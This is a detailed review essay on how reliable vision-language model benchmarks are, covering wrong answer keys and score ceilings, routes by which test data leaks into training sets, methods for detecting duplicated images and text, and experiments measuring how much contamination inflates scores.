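Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling instead of estimating the ceiling separately, so their index, S, measures only how tightly the top models cluster. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score about 79%, and they accept that this looks more like stagnation than saturation. The same doubt applies to VQA v2, where the best score has been stuck at about 87%. Finding out whether a plateau is a ceiling requires checking the answer keys.

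A faultless model gets no credit for an item whose key is wrong. On an ambiguous item it gets credit only if it happens to choose the same defensible answer as the person who wrote the key. If c is the share of items with clear and correct keys, a the share of ambiguous items and m the chance of such a match, then

ceiling = c + m × a.

If 92% of a test's items are sound, 4% have wrong answer keys and 4% have two defensible answers, the ceiling is 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 94%.

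Scoring rules can lower the ceiling further. On VQA, if all ten annotators gave different answers to a question, the highest possible score for that question is one third, even though all ten answers may be correct.

If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and a model scores 96%, up to three quarters of its apparent mistakes may be correct answers. Wrong keys can also lower scores substantially on hard tests. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 40.4% to 48.2%. On the items whose question or key the revision changed, the score rose from 19.0% to 48.9%.

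Researchers knew about such errors long before VLMs. Degtiarev and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Northcutt and colleagues with showing that wrong labels can change the ranking of models. ImageNet, whose labels other researchers have since revised, has several kinds of errors. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives the examples of a digital watch labeled "stopwatch" and a warplane labeled "projectile". Other photographs show several objects but have a label for only one, so a model that correctly names another gets no credit.

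Similar problems affect text benchmarks. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. If an otherwise perfect model lost the mark on every question with an error, it would score about 93.5%.

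### What happened when two people rechecked POPE

The clearest case for VLMs is POPE, which tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't there. It uses 500 COCO photographs and questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". They come from COCO's existing annotations, which cover 80 kinds of object. The test has three versions with the same 1,500 "yes" questions but different "no" questions. These ask about random objects in one version, common objects in another, and objects that often appear with those in the photograph in the third.

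Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people look at all the photographs again and agree on each answer.

| Original key | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" keys mostly come from lookalikes, such as a scooter that an annotator took for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. The wrong "no" keys come from objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous items depend on definitions, for example whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

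Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong keys, removed the ambiguous items and rescored 17 open models, which changed the ranking considerably. By F1, which is high when a model finds most of the objects present and claims few that are absent, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model says "yes" more readily, which had raised its score because many of the original keys were wrongly "yes".

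In a later test on POPE, many of the apparent errors came from the answer keys. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that lets a VLM answer some questions after a single look at the image and passes others on for a closer check. Under the original keys, 234 of its single-look answers were wrong. Under the corrected keys, 137 of those are right, 41 concern items that Neuhaus and Hein removed as ambiguous, and only 56 are still wrong. The wrong keys had also made the method's confidence estimates look worse than they were. With the corrected keys, one estimate's score for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from about 80% to 89%, where 50% is chance.

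### Can a model score above the ceiling?

A model that scores higher than the percentage of answer keys that are correct must have matched some of the incorrect ones. Reading the images correctly would give it no reason to choose those answers. The most worrying explanation is that it learned the errors, either because it saw the keys in training or because it trained on material with the same mistakes.

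On the "yes" half of POPE, at most 90.7% of the answer keys are right, even if every ambiguous one counts as correct. Five of the 17 models nevertheless agreed with more than 90.7% of the keys. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the highest agreement, 95.9%, so it must have agreed with at least 56% of the wrong keys.

In this case, though, a bias toward "yes" is a simpler explanation than memory. The same model also answered "yes" to about a fifth of the items whose key was "no". A model that answers "yes" too often will match a wrong "yes" in the key without having seen it. It may also mistake a scooter for a motorcycle for the same reason the annotator did. No model exceeded the ceiling on the two halves combined. The best accuracy on the version with random objects was 94.7%, just under the ceiling of about 95.2%.

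A score above the ceiling therefore justifies investigation but does not prove contamination. Stronger evidence would be a model reproducing arbitrary errors in the answer key, such as a B where the designer obviously meant C, because looking at the image or guessing sensibly would not lead to those answers. The estimate of the ceiling can also be wrong, and it is much less certain for most vision-language benchmarks than for POPE.

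### Audits of other vision-language benchmarks

Few teams can recheck thousands of items by hand, so most use models to pick out the suspicious ones. DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) did this for 33 datasets. It ran 27 small VLMs and flagged every item that all of them got wrong. It then gave GPT-5.2 the image, question and answer key for each flagged item, and removed the item if GPT-5.2 judged the key wrong, the question ambiguous or the image too blurry.

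| Benchmark | Items | Missed by all 27 models | Removed as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 24.3% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 17.2% |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 59 | 4.8% |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 342 | 4.2% |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | 38 | 2.6% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | 152 | 2.5% |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 1.4% |
| VQA v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 0.7% |
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 6 | 0.04% |

These percentages may be higher or lower than the true error rates. The method misses a wrong key if even one of the 27 models happened to agree with it, which can easily happen on a multiple-choice test, especially if the models have trained on similar keys. This biases the percentages downward. But the team also told the judge to reject an item when in doubt, since they had plenty of others, and this biases the percentages upward, especially in difficult subjects where the judge may be unable to work out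 the answer.

For MMMU-Pro, the second problem is probably the larger one. The best model in Vals AI's four-option test scored 90.64%, above the 75.7% ceiling that would apply if 24.3% of the items were faulty and a faultless model failed them all. A model with that score on all 1,730 items would have to agree with the key on at least 258 of the 420 that DatologyAI removed, whereas guessing among four options would give about 105. Many of these items are probably valid questions that were too hard for small models and for the judge. Some may be ambiguous questions on which strong models choose the expected answer, and contamination could account for others.

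Gemini 3 Pro's result on AI2D is harder to explain. The judge found 72 wrong answer keys among the benchmark's 3,088 items, which would put the ceiling at about 97.7% even if models lost no marks on ambiguous items. The higher of the model's two published scores, 98.7%, is a point above that. Either the judge was wrong about a good part of the 72, or the model agreed with many wrong keys, or the two teams used different versions of the questions. The lower score, 94.1%, is below the ceiling, which is another reason not to rely on the 98.7%.

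The original MMMU seems to have no published audit of its answer key, so its ceiling is unknown. The closest evidence comes from JMMMU, a Japanese benchmark with some questions translated from MMMU. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025), which introduces a successor to JMMMU, corrects mistakes in two items and reports a fault in the grading program. Recent models often discuss every option before they choose one, and the program sometimes picked up the wrong letter. When it found no letter, it chose an answer at random. A model that answered every question correctly would lose marks under such a program, even if the answer key had no errors.

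Degtiarev and colleagues looked for suspicious answer keys in MMStar, a 1,500-item test whose designers selected questions that need the image. They ran three VLMs and flagged the 134 items (8.9%) on which all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. An earlier version of their program had filled in some missing answers from the key, and fixing this raised the count elevenfold.

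Degtiarev and colleagues call these items candidates because models often make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between items. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence that the key is wrong than agreement among three independent people would be. Candidates were most common in questions about fine visual detail (14.4%), where a weakness shared by the models is as plausible an explanation as a wrong key. The researchers leave the final decision to human reviewers, and note that separate work with new human labels found a similar rate of errors in MMStar.

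Checking only suspicious items finds errors efficiently, but it can't show how common they are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, acknowledges this limit. Its corrections come from items where one system's confident answer was marked wrong, and the error rate in the rest of the test is unknown. The team left about 95 more items unchanged because a capable system disagreed with the key but the key could not be proven wrong. A random sample would give a better estimate. If experts checked 300 randomly chosen items and found 12 wrong keys, the estimated error rate would be 4%, give or take about two points.

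Human scores can't substitute for this, because people also get sound questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, gave each of its 315 draft questions to several raters and dropped those that fewer than three out of four solved. A reviewer examined 248 wrong answers and attributed 244 to rater error and four to a faulty question or answer key. The test's ceiling is therefore probably close to 100%, well above a typical person's score.

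### When is saturation good news?

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability and its answer keys are sound, scores near the ceiling may simply mean that models have mastered the task. A test that every competent model passes can still catch a new model that fails it. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst on a benchmark with known faults, because people may conclude that a question about AI's abilities has been settled.

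With POPE's corrected answer keys, 98.0% of the single-look answers in *SpecLook* are right. This suggests that VLMs can now recognise common objects in everyday photographs very reliably, at least on the questions that the method doesn't pass on for a closer check. But the corrections did not make POPE much better at separating strong models. Neuhaus and Hein found that many of them still got more than 90% right on both the "yes" and the "no" items. They recommend adding DASH-B, which asks the same kind of question about images that are more likely to make a model report an object that isn't there.

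## How does test data get into training, and how much overlap has been found?

Audits of training data have found copies of between 0% and about 20% of a benchmark's test images, with most figures below 5%. These figures depend heavily on how similar two images must be to count as copies. Most audits compare only the images, so they don't show whether the questions and answers leaked too.

### Routes into the training data

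Web crawls are the least deliberate way for test data to get into training. Developers collect captioned images from across the web, and benchmark designers often took their images from the same places. Most of the test photographs in COCO, ImageNet and similar datasets come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so a crawler can pick up a copy from any web page without coming across the benchmark itself. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) calls this image-only leakage, because the model trains on the picture without the benchmark's annotation. In full leakage, it trains on both. Training on a crawl that includes a published test file with its answers breaks the rule against training on the test split, even if nobody intended it.

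Many datasets also share source images. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public datasets into an open training collection of 24 million samples. It includes COCO photographs with notes on their colours, long AI-written captions, transcriptions of visible text and several sets of questions. Writing new questions about existing photographs is accepted practice, but it makes the training and test splits hard to keep apart. As Ramos and colleagues point out, COCO's 2017 training split contains the 2014 validation images. A developer can therefore train on the 2017 split and test on the 2014 one without noticing that they share images. Some researchers also add COCO's validation images to the training data to improve a model, while others report results on those same images.

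Diagrams and exam questions circulate in a similar way. Wiedmann and colleagues found three versions of AI2D online and merged them. MMStar's designers selected its items from earlier benchmarks, so if one of those items leaks from its original benchmark, part of MMStar has leaked too.

Training datasets openly include benchmarks' official training splits, which most benchmarks allow. The DocVQA portion of FineVision, for example, has exactly as many questions as DocVQA's official training split.

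Paraphrased and translated copies, which Angulo and colleagues count as direct contamination, are harder to trace. People who build training sets rewrite a lot of material for good reasons, such as keeping models from learning one fixed wording. For MAmmoTH-VL, a collection of about 12 million training samples, researchers used AI models to turn existing annotations into longer, step-by-step answers. If a test item is among the sources, a model can learn the same answer from the rewritten copy. Translated copies are even harder to find. JMMMU contains Japanese versions of some MMMU questions, which a search for English phrases would not find, although an image search still could if the picture was unchanged.

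Developers may also generate new training questions in the style of a benchmark. This leaks no test items and no rule forbids it, though questions that copy a benchmark's answer patterns can teach shortcuts. The DatologyAI Team (2026), whose company sells data curation, is unusually open about the practice in *20/20 Vision Language Models*. It used the formats of 11 benchmarks to guide its synthetic questions or its data mix, and kept nine others out of those decisions. Compared with a model trained on uncurated data, its two-billion-parameter model gained 15.4 points on the 11 and 7.2 on the nine. The larger gain on the 11 comes entirely from four tests of locating objects in a picture. On the other seven, the model gained only 4.8 points, less than on the nine.

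### Matching word sequences

The simplest way to find leaked text is to search for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a typical clean-up program. It looks for n-grams of length 8 to 13 that also occur in a benchmark, deletes each match with up to 200 characters on either side, and discards any document that needs more than ten cuts. It ignores n-grams that occur more than 10,000 times in the training data, since those are usually stock phrases.

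A match doesn't prove a leak, so someone still has to look at the matches. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which audits text-only training data, warns that two questions can share 13 words because both use the same template, formula or standard instruction.

Many visual questions are too short for a text search to match. The RealWorldQA question "What is the speed limit on this road?" has only eight words and 37 characters. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for training VLMs to reason, looks for matching 13-grams and skips questions of fewer than 50 characters, so only its image search could find this item.

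DatologyAI uses shorter sequences and requires the image to match as well. For each test item, its program joins the question and answer and computes

C = (n-grams of the test item that also occur in the training sample) / (n-grams of the test item).

By default, n is 4, or 3 if the item has fewer than ten words. The program removes a training sample if C is at least 0.8 and the image similarity is at least 0.95.

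Suppose a test item is "How many bars are shown? 7". It has six words, so it contains four three-word sequences. A training sample with the same question but the answer 5 shares three of the four, so C is 0.75 and the sample stays. With the answer 7, C is 1. The answer matters much less in longer items. If the question has nine words and the answer one, six of the seven four-word sequences come from the question alone, so a sample with the same question and a different answer has a C of 0.86.

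Requiring both the image and the text to match avoids removing every chart with the question "What is the title of this chart?", but it misses some leaks. A training caption such as "a residential street with a 35 mph sign" reveals the answer to a benchmark question about the speed limit in the same image without repeating the question's wording. DatologyAI deliberately keeps benchmark images paired with new text, which it considers legitimate training data. Other developers remove a sample whenever its image matches. This protects the benchmark better, but it removes a lot of training data if the benchmark uses COCO photographs, because so many training samples use them too.

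### Matching images

An ordinary file hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes, finds only exact copies. If someone resizes a photograph or saves it again as a JPEG, the code changes completely. A perceptual hash records the coarse visual pattern of the image, usually in 64 bits, and a program counts how many bits differ between two images' hashes. *M3OPD-Reasoner* accepts up to four differing bits and then confirms the match with a longer, 256-bit hash.

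Perceptual hashes survive mild compression and resizing, but flips, crops and colour shifts can defeat them. *MONET* (2026), a large open collection of images, also gives examples of unrelated pictures whose hashes differ by a single bit because they have similar colours and layout. Documents are especially difficult because different pages can have the same layout and therefore the same hash, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model family. The Apertus team uses hashing to remove duplicate photographs but considers it unsuitable for documents and web pages. Shared layouts would also affect a search for leaked DocVQA pages.

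Searches for duplicate images can return far more false matches than real ones. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a paper on a cell-biology benchmark, compared 4,428 test images with 327,601 training images. A single perceptual hash flagged 22,768 pairs. Only 45 pairs matched on two different hashes, and none of those were duplicates. *ReVA* (2026), a paper on a small visual assistant, compared about 558,000 training images with COCO and another photograph collection, and every flagged pair was a false match.

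Embeddings, the vectors that an image encoder produces, are more flexible. The program measures the angle between two embeddings, and a cosine similarity of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Ramos and colleagues tested this on Flickr30k, a set of 31,783 photographs. They flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured 5,000 of the photographs and checked whether the program could still match them to the originals. They chose similarity thresholds of 0.98 for identical images and 0.95 for near-identical ones.

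Both thresholds caught every unaltered copy, but the lower one caught only 16% of the altered copies and the higher one 8%. Some of the alterations, such as inverted colours, are rare on the web, so the method probably does better on ordinary copies. Still, finding no matches at 0.95 is weak evidence that no altered copy is present.

The lower threshold can also produce false matches. On Flickr30k, it produced at most one false match per five million or so comparisons. At that rate, every test image would have some 85 false matches in LAION-400M, the largest collection that Ramos and colleagues searched, which has about 407 million images. The true rate must be far lower, since fewer than 11% of the test images from any dataset matched anything, but a trial on 31,783 photographs is too small to show how many of the matches are genuine. Ramos and colleagues' near-identical pairs often show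 the same person or object in a different pose rather than the same image.

The choice of encoder matters too. In this trial, DINOv2, which DatologyAI uses, did worse than CLIP on crops, flips and rotations, which Ramos and colleagues say are the most common changes when images move between datasets. Wiedmann and colleagues use an encoder trained to recognise copies. It still labels charts as duplicates when they share a template but have different numbers, and it misses some copies of hand drawings.

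*MoLE* (2026), a method for visual reasoning, combines several of these techniques. Its program checks file hashes first, then uses two perceptual hashes and DINOv2 to find candidates. Finally, it finds corresponding points in each candidate pair, uses them to align the pictures and compares the pixels. The points need to cover only a small part of each picture, so this comparison can recognise crops, and it also removes many lookalikes. The comparison would be too slow to run on every possible pair, so it can't catch copies that the earlier steps miss.

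### How much overlap have audits found?

The best-known early audit is in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. The researchers searched CLIP's 400 million training images for test images from 35 datasets and found none from nine of them. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%.

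To estimate how much this had helped CLIP, they compared its accuracy on the whole test with its accuracy on the items without a detected copy. The difference is

accuracy on all items − accuracy on clean items = o × (accuracy on copied items − accuracy on clean items),

where o is the share of copied items. It exceeded 0.1 points on only seven datasets and was statistically significant on two. The largest was 0.6 points, on the bird-recognition test Birdsnap, which had 12.1% overlap.

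The formula explains much of this result. With 2.2% overlap, even a 20-point advantage on the copied items would raise the total by only 0.44 points. But Country211, a test of recognising the country where a photograph was taken, had 21.5% overlap and still gained only 0.2 points, which means an advantage of less than one point on the copied images. Radford and colleagues found that the training captions often didn't mention the location, so training on the copied images often didn't teach CLIP the answers.

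*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) objects that the comparison is not rigorous, because the copied images may differ from the rest in other ways. Radford and colleagues had already raised this concern. On Kinetics-700, a video test, CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the supposed copies, many of which were black frames between scenes. Such differences in difficulty could hide a benefit from real copies. Radford and colleagues also could not check how many copies their detector had missed among 400 million images.

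The reassuring result is therefore fairly good evidence about training on images with loosely related captions, but much weaker evidence about today's VLMs, whose instruction data often pair an image with a specific question and its answer.

Ramos and colleagues later found the following shares of test images in LAION-400M, counting identical and near-identical images together.

| Dataset | Test images with a match in LAION-400M |
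|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

Identical images made up about 3% of the OpenImages and TextCaps test sets. The two results are not independent, since TextCaps takes its photographs from OpenImages.

Overlap has also been found between the splits of single datasets. In ImageNet, 789 of the 50,000 validation images had an identical copy in the training split. In 778 of these cases, the two copies had different labels, so a model that memorised the training label would get the validation image wrong.

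A stricter audit of other web collections found far less overlap. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) compared 25,417 test images with three widely used training sets. A copy-detection model flagged 1,195 pairs, but manual inspection confirmed copies of only 15 test images (0.06%). Some of the difference from the LAION result comes from the choice of datasets, but much of it may come from checking the matches by hand.

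### Instruction-tuning data

Leaks into instruction data are more worrying because that data is closer to the format of a test. Wiedmann and colleagues compared four open training collections with the images from 66 public test sets. The last column shows their overlap rates multiplied by the number of images in each collection.

| Training collection | Images | Share similar to a test image | Approximate number |
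|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 |

FineVision has the lowest rate but the largest number of matching images, because it is much bigger. A model that trains on all of it may see more test images than one that trains on The Cauldron. These rates are shares of the training images, while those for LAION are shares of the test images, so they can't be compared directly. Some of the matches will be lookalikes, such as charts with a common template.

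DatologyAI, which requires the text to match too, removed only 0.19% of its training samples after comparing them with 62 test sets. Even this can be a lot for a small benchmark. Samples that matched MathVista made up 0.064% of the data, which would be about 6,400 in a collection of 10 million. That is an average of about six for each of the 1,000 questions in the usual version of the test, though the matches are probably concentrated on a few popular source datasets.

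*Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives counts for three open datasets that other developers can also download.

| Training dataset | MMBench | MMMU | AI2D | MMStar | MathVista | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity Onevision | 3,459 | 331 | 902 | 3,056 | 2,827 | 826 |
| MMInstruct-QA | 1,349 | 17 | 0 | 265 | 0 | 1 |
| MMEvol | 1,842 | 140 | 645 | 1,041 | 750 | 380 |

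The counts are of training samples whose images duplicate a benchmark image, and they don't show how many of those samples also contain the test question. MMStar has only 1,500 items, so the 3,056 matches in Infinity Onevision must include repeated images. A leak in one dataset can spread to collections built from it, such as FineVision, which uses MMEvol as one of its sources.

### What developers disclose about cleaning their data

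Park and colleagues observe that many recent models are released without any description of decontamination, and that checking a whole pretraining collection is prohibitively expensive. Vo likewise wrote in 2026 that careful deduplication was not yet standard practice. Detailed accounts come mostly from open models and research projects.

The Kwai report is among the more informative, but its search is stricter than it appears. The program lists the positions of the ones in each 64-bit perceptual hash and accepts a pair only if the two lists overlap by more than 95%. About half of the bits are ones, so two hashes that differ in just two bits overlap by about 94%, and the program doesn't count the images as duplicates. The developers intend the check to catch partial crops and local edits, but it probably misses most of them, so the true counts may be higher. The table also omits ChartQA,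 on which a later Keye-VL model has the best score in Clark and colleagues' comparison.

*M3OPD-Reasoner* publishes its full set of rules, which makes the search repeatable, and reports removing 1,227 training rows, nearly half of them videos. That count does not show how many test items had leaked or how many copies remain. *ReVA* warns that some overlap may have survived its cleaning. *OmniVCBench* tested how many artificially altered images its detector would catch.

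Developers also differ in what they do after finding a match. Wiedmann and colleagues describe decontamination as part of building FineVision, and they studied the effect of removing the flagged images. But they released the collection with those images still in it, because a match is not proof of a leak. They leave the removal to whoever trains on the collection and provide tools for it. The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of text models, excluded a training dataset only if it overlapped with more than 2% of their evaluation suite, according to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*.

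Removing copies before training works only for benchmarks the developer knows about, as Radford and colleagues noted in 2021. If designers later build a test from old web pages, its images may already be in the training data.

Cleaning the image-text data does not remove the unimodal contamination that Song and colleagues describe. DatologyAI built its models on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models and acknowledges that its search could not remove anything the language models had already memorised.

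## How many points can contamination add, and can outsiders detect it?

When researchers deliberately trained models on test items, scores rose by 0 to 47 points. The gain depended more on how intensively a model trained on the items than on whether it had seen them at all. Outsiders have several tests for contamination, but these often miss contaminated models or flag clean ones. None has shown whether today's leading commercial models trained on a benchmark.

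### Training on the test on purpose

Park and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the questions and answers of RealWorldQA and MMStar. They trained each model on the items up to three times, because developers rarely repeat instruction data more than that. Some runs updated all of the language model's weights, and others used LoRA, which takes fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

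The researchers then tested each model on the original items and on copies with the image altered so that a different option was correct. The table gives scores for the clean model and for the contaminated model after three passes (one pass in the last row).

| Model | Training data with leaked items | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MMStar | 62.0% → 97.2% | 78.2% → 49.1% |
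| Qwen2-VL-7B | Six benchmarks, including MMStar | 62.0% → 99.0% | 78.2% → 56.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar | 37.8% → 54.3% | 69.3% → 38.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Six benchmarks, including MMStar | 37.8% → 85.3% | 69.3% → 52.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RealWorldQA | 52.1% → 79.6% | 56.4% → 44.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | RealWorldQA | 51.1% → 77.1% | 57.3% → 34.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RealWorldQA within 665,000 other examples | 52.1% → 51.8% | 56.4% → 50.0% |

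After Qwen2-VL-7B trained on the test, its score on a subset of MMStar rose from 62.0% to 99.0%. On the altered images, its score fell by 22 points to 56.0%. Its new score on the original items was therefore no guide to how well it could read similar images.

LLaVA-1.5-7B learned far less from three passes through MMStar alone than from three passes through the mixture of six benchmarks. Park and colleagues define the degree of contamination as copies times passes, which is the same or nearly the same in both runs. But the model updates its weights once per 128 examples, so it made about 35 updates on MMStar alone and about 264 on the mixture. Some MMStar items may also have been in the mixture twice, since they came from earlier benchmarks. The number of times a model sees an item is not enough to predict how well the model will remember that item.

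### A leak diluted by other data

A more realistic case is a few test items mixed into a huge training set. In the last row of the table, the 765 RealWorldQA items made up about one in 870 training examples, and the model saw each of them once. On the original images, it got 228 of 440 items right, no better than the clean model's 229. With only 440 items, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a gain of a few points, but it rules out anything like the 27-point gain from concentrated training.

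Song and colleagues found a clear effect at a similar dilution when they added 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to LLaVA's instruction data. The score rose from 61.4% to 71.5% with the questions at the beginning, 69.4% with them in the middle and 70.2% with them at the end, an average gain of nine points. Questions at the beginning helped as much as those at the end, so later training did not erase their effect.

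Part of the nine-point gain probably comes from practice with similar questions rather than from memorized answers. School science questions follow a few recurring patterns, and official training questions alone had added about three points. RealWorldQA's street scenes vary more, which may be why a diluted leak raised scores so little there.

Estimates from other kinds of test fall in the same range. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of systems that check factual claims using images, puts the largest gain from contamination at 11.3 points of macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the possible verdicts. Larger models may gain more. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues in which even limited contamination raised scores substantially, especially for larger models.

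### How many items would a model have to memorise?

A simple mixture formula shows how much memory a given gain requires. Suppose a model has memorised a share f of the items and answers the rest with its true accuracy a. Its score is then

s = f + (1 − f)a,

and contamination adds f(1 − a). Solving for f gives

f = (s − a) / (1 − a).

A model with a true accuracy of 80% would have to memorise 85% of the test to score 97%, since f = 0.17/0.20 = 0.85. The formula assumes that the memorised items are a random sample. If the model memorised only items it would otherwise miss, 17% of the test would be enough, but that is still 85% of its mistakes.

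The same leak adds fewer points to a more accurate model. If a model has memorised 5% of the items, it gains 2.5 points if its true accuracy is 50%, 1 point if it is 80% and 0.25 points if it is 95%. Most audits of training data have found copies of less than 5% of a benchmark's test images. Leaks of that size can't lift a mediocre model's score into the high nineties, but they can reverse the ranking of two models half a point apart. The true share of leaked items could be larger, because audits can miss copied images and question text can leak too.

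If the nine-point gain on ScienceQA came entirely from memory, f would be about 23%. For Qwen2-VL-7B's rise from 62.0% to 99.0%, f would be 97%. But a model that answered 97% of the items from memory alone would get almost none of those right once the correct answers changed, and Qwen2-VL-7B still got 56.0% right. Even a heavily contaminated model often uses the image. The formula is useful for judging whether leaked items could explain a gain, but it doesn't describe well how a model combines memory with the image.

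### Detecting a leak by changing the picture

Park and colleagues designed the altered images as a test that outsiders could run without access to the training data:

1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o describes a scene in which that answer would be right, based on the question and the original image.
3. An image generator draws the scene along the outlines of the original photograph, so the layout stays much the same.
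4. A person removes every item that no longer has one clear answer.
5. The examiner compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered items, and flags the model if it does worse on the altered ones.

Image generators still struggle with text and complicated shapes, and human reviewers kept only 440 of 765 RealWorldQA items and 495 of 1,500 MMStar items in the fourth step. An AI model can do this filtering instead. OpenAI's o3 kept 294 RealWorldQA items, 253 of which the human reviewers had also kept. Descriptions and automatic filtering cost less than $3.50 per thousand items, and each image takes 15 to 20 seconds of computing.

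The test flagged every contaminated model in the main experiments and none of the clean ones. It also worked with real photographs instead of generated ones. On NaturalBench, which pairs similar photographs that have different answers, a model trained on one photograph of each pair scored 98.6% on the photographs it had seen and 53.1% on their partners. So the artificial look of generated images can't fully explain the drop.

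Clean models do better on the altered items because the generator tends to draw the decisive detail large and clear. Park and colleagues see this as a safeguard, since extra difficulty can't explain a drop. But it also gives a contaminated model room to hide. Let b be the clean model's accuracy on the altered items, and suppose that a memorised item always produces the old answer, which is now wrong. The contaminated model then scores (1 − f)b on the altered items, and the test flags it only if

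f > (b − a) / (1 + b − a).

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, a is 37.8% and b is 69.3%, so the threshold is 24%. The model could memorise almost that share of the items and gain 15 points without the contamination being detected. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the threshold is 14%, which allows a gain of about five points. RealWorldQA is a more sensitive test because its altered items are only slightly easier than the originals.

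After one pass of training on MMStar, one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B improved by less than two points on the original items but fell from 69.3% to 32.1% on the altered ones. Memorization of items the model could already answer might explain part of this drop, but general damage from fine-tuning is another likely cause. Park and colleagues compare the contaminated models only with the untouched original, not with a model trained equally long on other questions, so they can't separate the two causes.

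Light contamination is also hard to detect. When RealWorldQA made up one in 870 training examples, the model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones. Park and colleagues count this as a detection, but the difference is eight items out of 440, well within sampling error. Comparing the model with a clean one, which scored 56.4% on the altered items, is more convincing, but outsiders have no clean copy of a commercial model.

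Rewording the leaked questions can also shrink the signal. After one training pass on MMStar questions paraphrased by GPT-4o, one LLaVA model scored 47.3% on the originals and 46.1% on the altered items, a gap of six items. With written answers instead of multiple choice, three of the four models trained for one pass escaped detection. They gained about 15 points on the leaked items but also improved on the altered ones.

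### Changing the options or removing the picture

Park and colleagues also tested the same contaminated models with several methods that leave the image unchanged. One of these, CircularEval, was introduced with MMBench. It rotates the answer options and gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. A model that has memorised "B" should fail when the correct answer moves to C.

Choice confusion makes an item easier by replacing its wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. A question about a speed limit might have the options "50", "a giraffe" and "blue". An uncontaminated model should score much higher on the changed items, but a model that has memorised the originals may not. The table shows how much each change affected the score on MMStar.

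| Change to the item | Clean LLaVA | Contaminated LLaVA | Clean Qwen | Contaminated Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | +31.5 | −16.2 to −8.3 | +16.2 | −43.0 to −7.1 |
| CircularEval | −11.7 | −28.7 to +1.2 | −6.1 | −40.2 to −6.1 |
| Choice confusion | +34.1 | +1.0 to +21.0 | +32.3 | −2.8 to +16.0 |

CircularEval failed because the results for clean and contaminated models overlap. After full fine-tuning for three passes, Qwen2-VL-7B still got 92.7% of the items right in every rotation. It had apparently memorised the text of the correct option rather than its letter. One LLaVA model's score rose by 1.2 points. A stricter rule can't produce a higher score on the same answers, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

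Choice confusion works for someone who has a clean copy of the model, since every contaminated model gained less than its clean counterpart. Without a clean copy, a small gain is ambiguous, because a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than five points, contaminated or not. Park and colleagues count the test as successful only if a contaminated model's score falls, so by their criterion it failed on LLaVA, whose score never fell.

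In the text-only test, an examiner withholds the images and checks whether the model's accuracy is higher than that of a clean version. The test requires a clean version and isn't reliable even with one. LLaVA's text-only accuracy on MMStar rose from 19.4% to as much as 30.5% in some contaminated versions, but fell to 8.7% after three passes of full fine-tuning.

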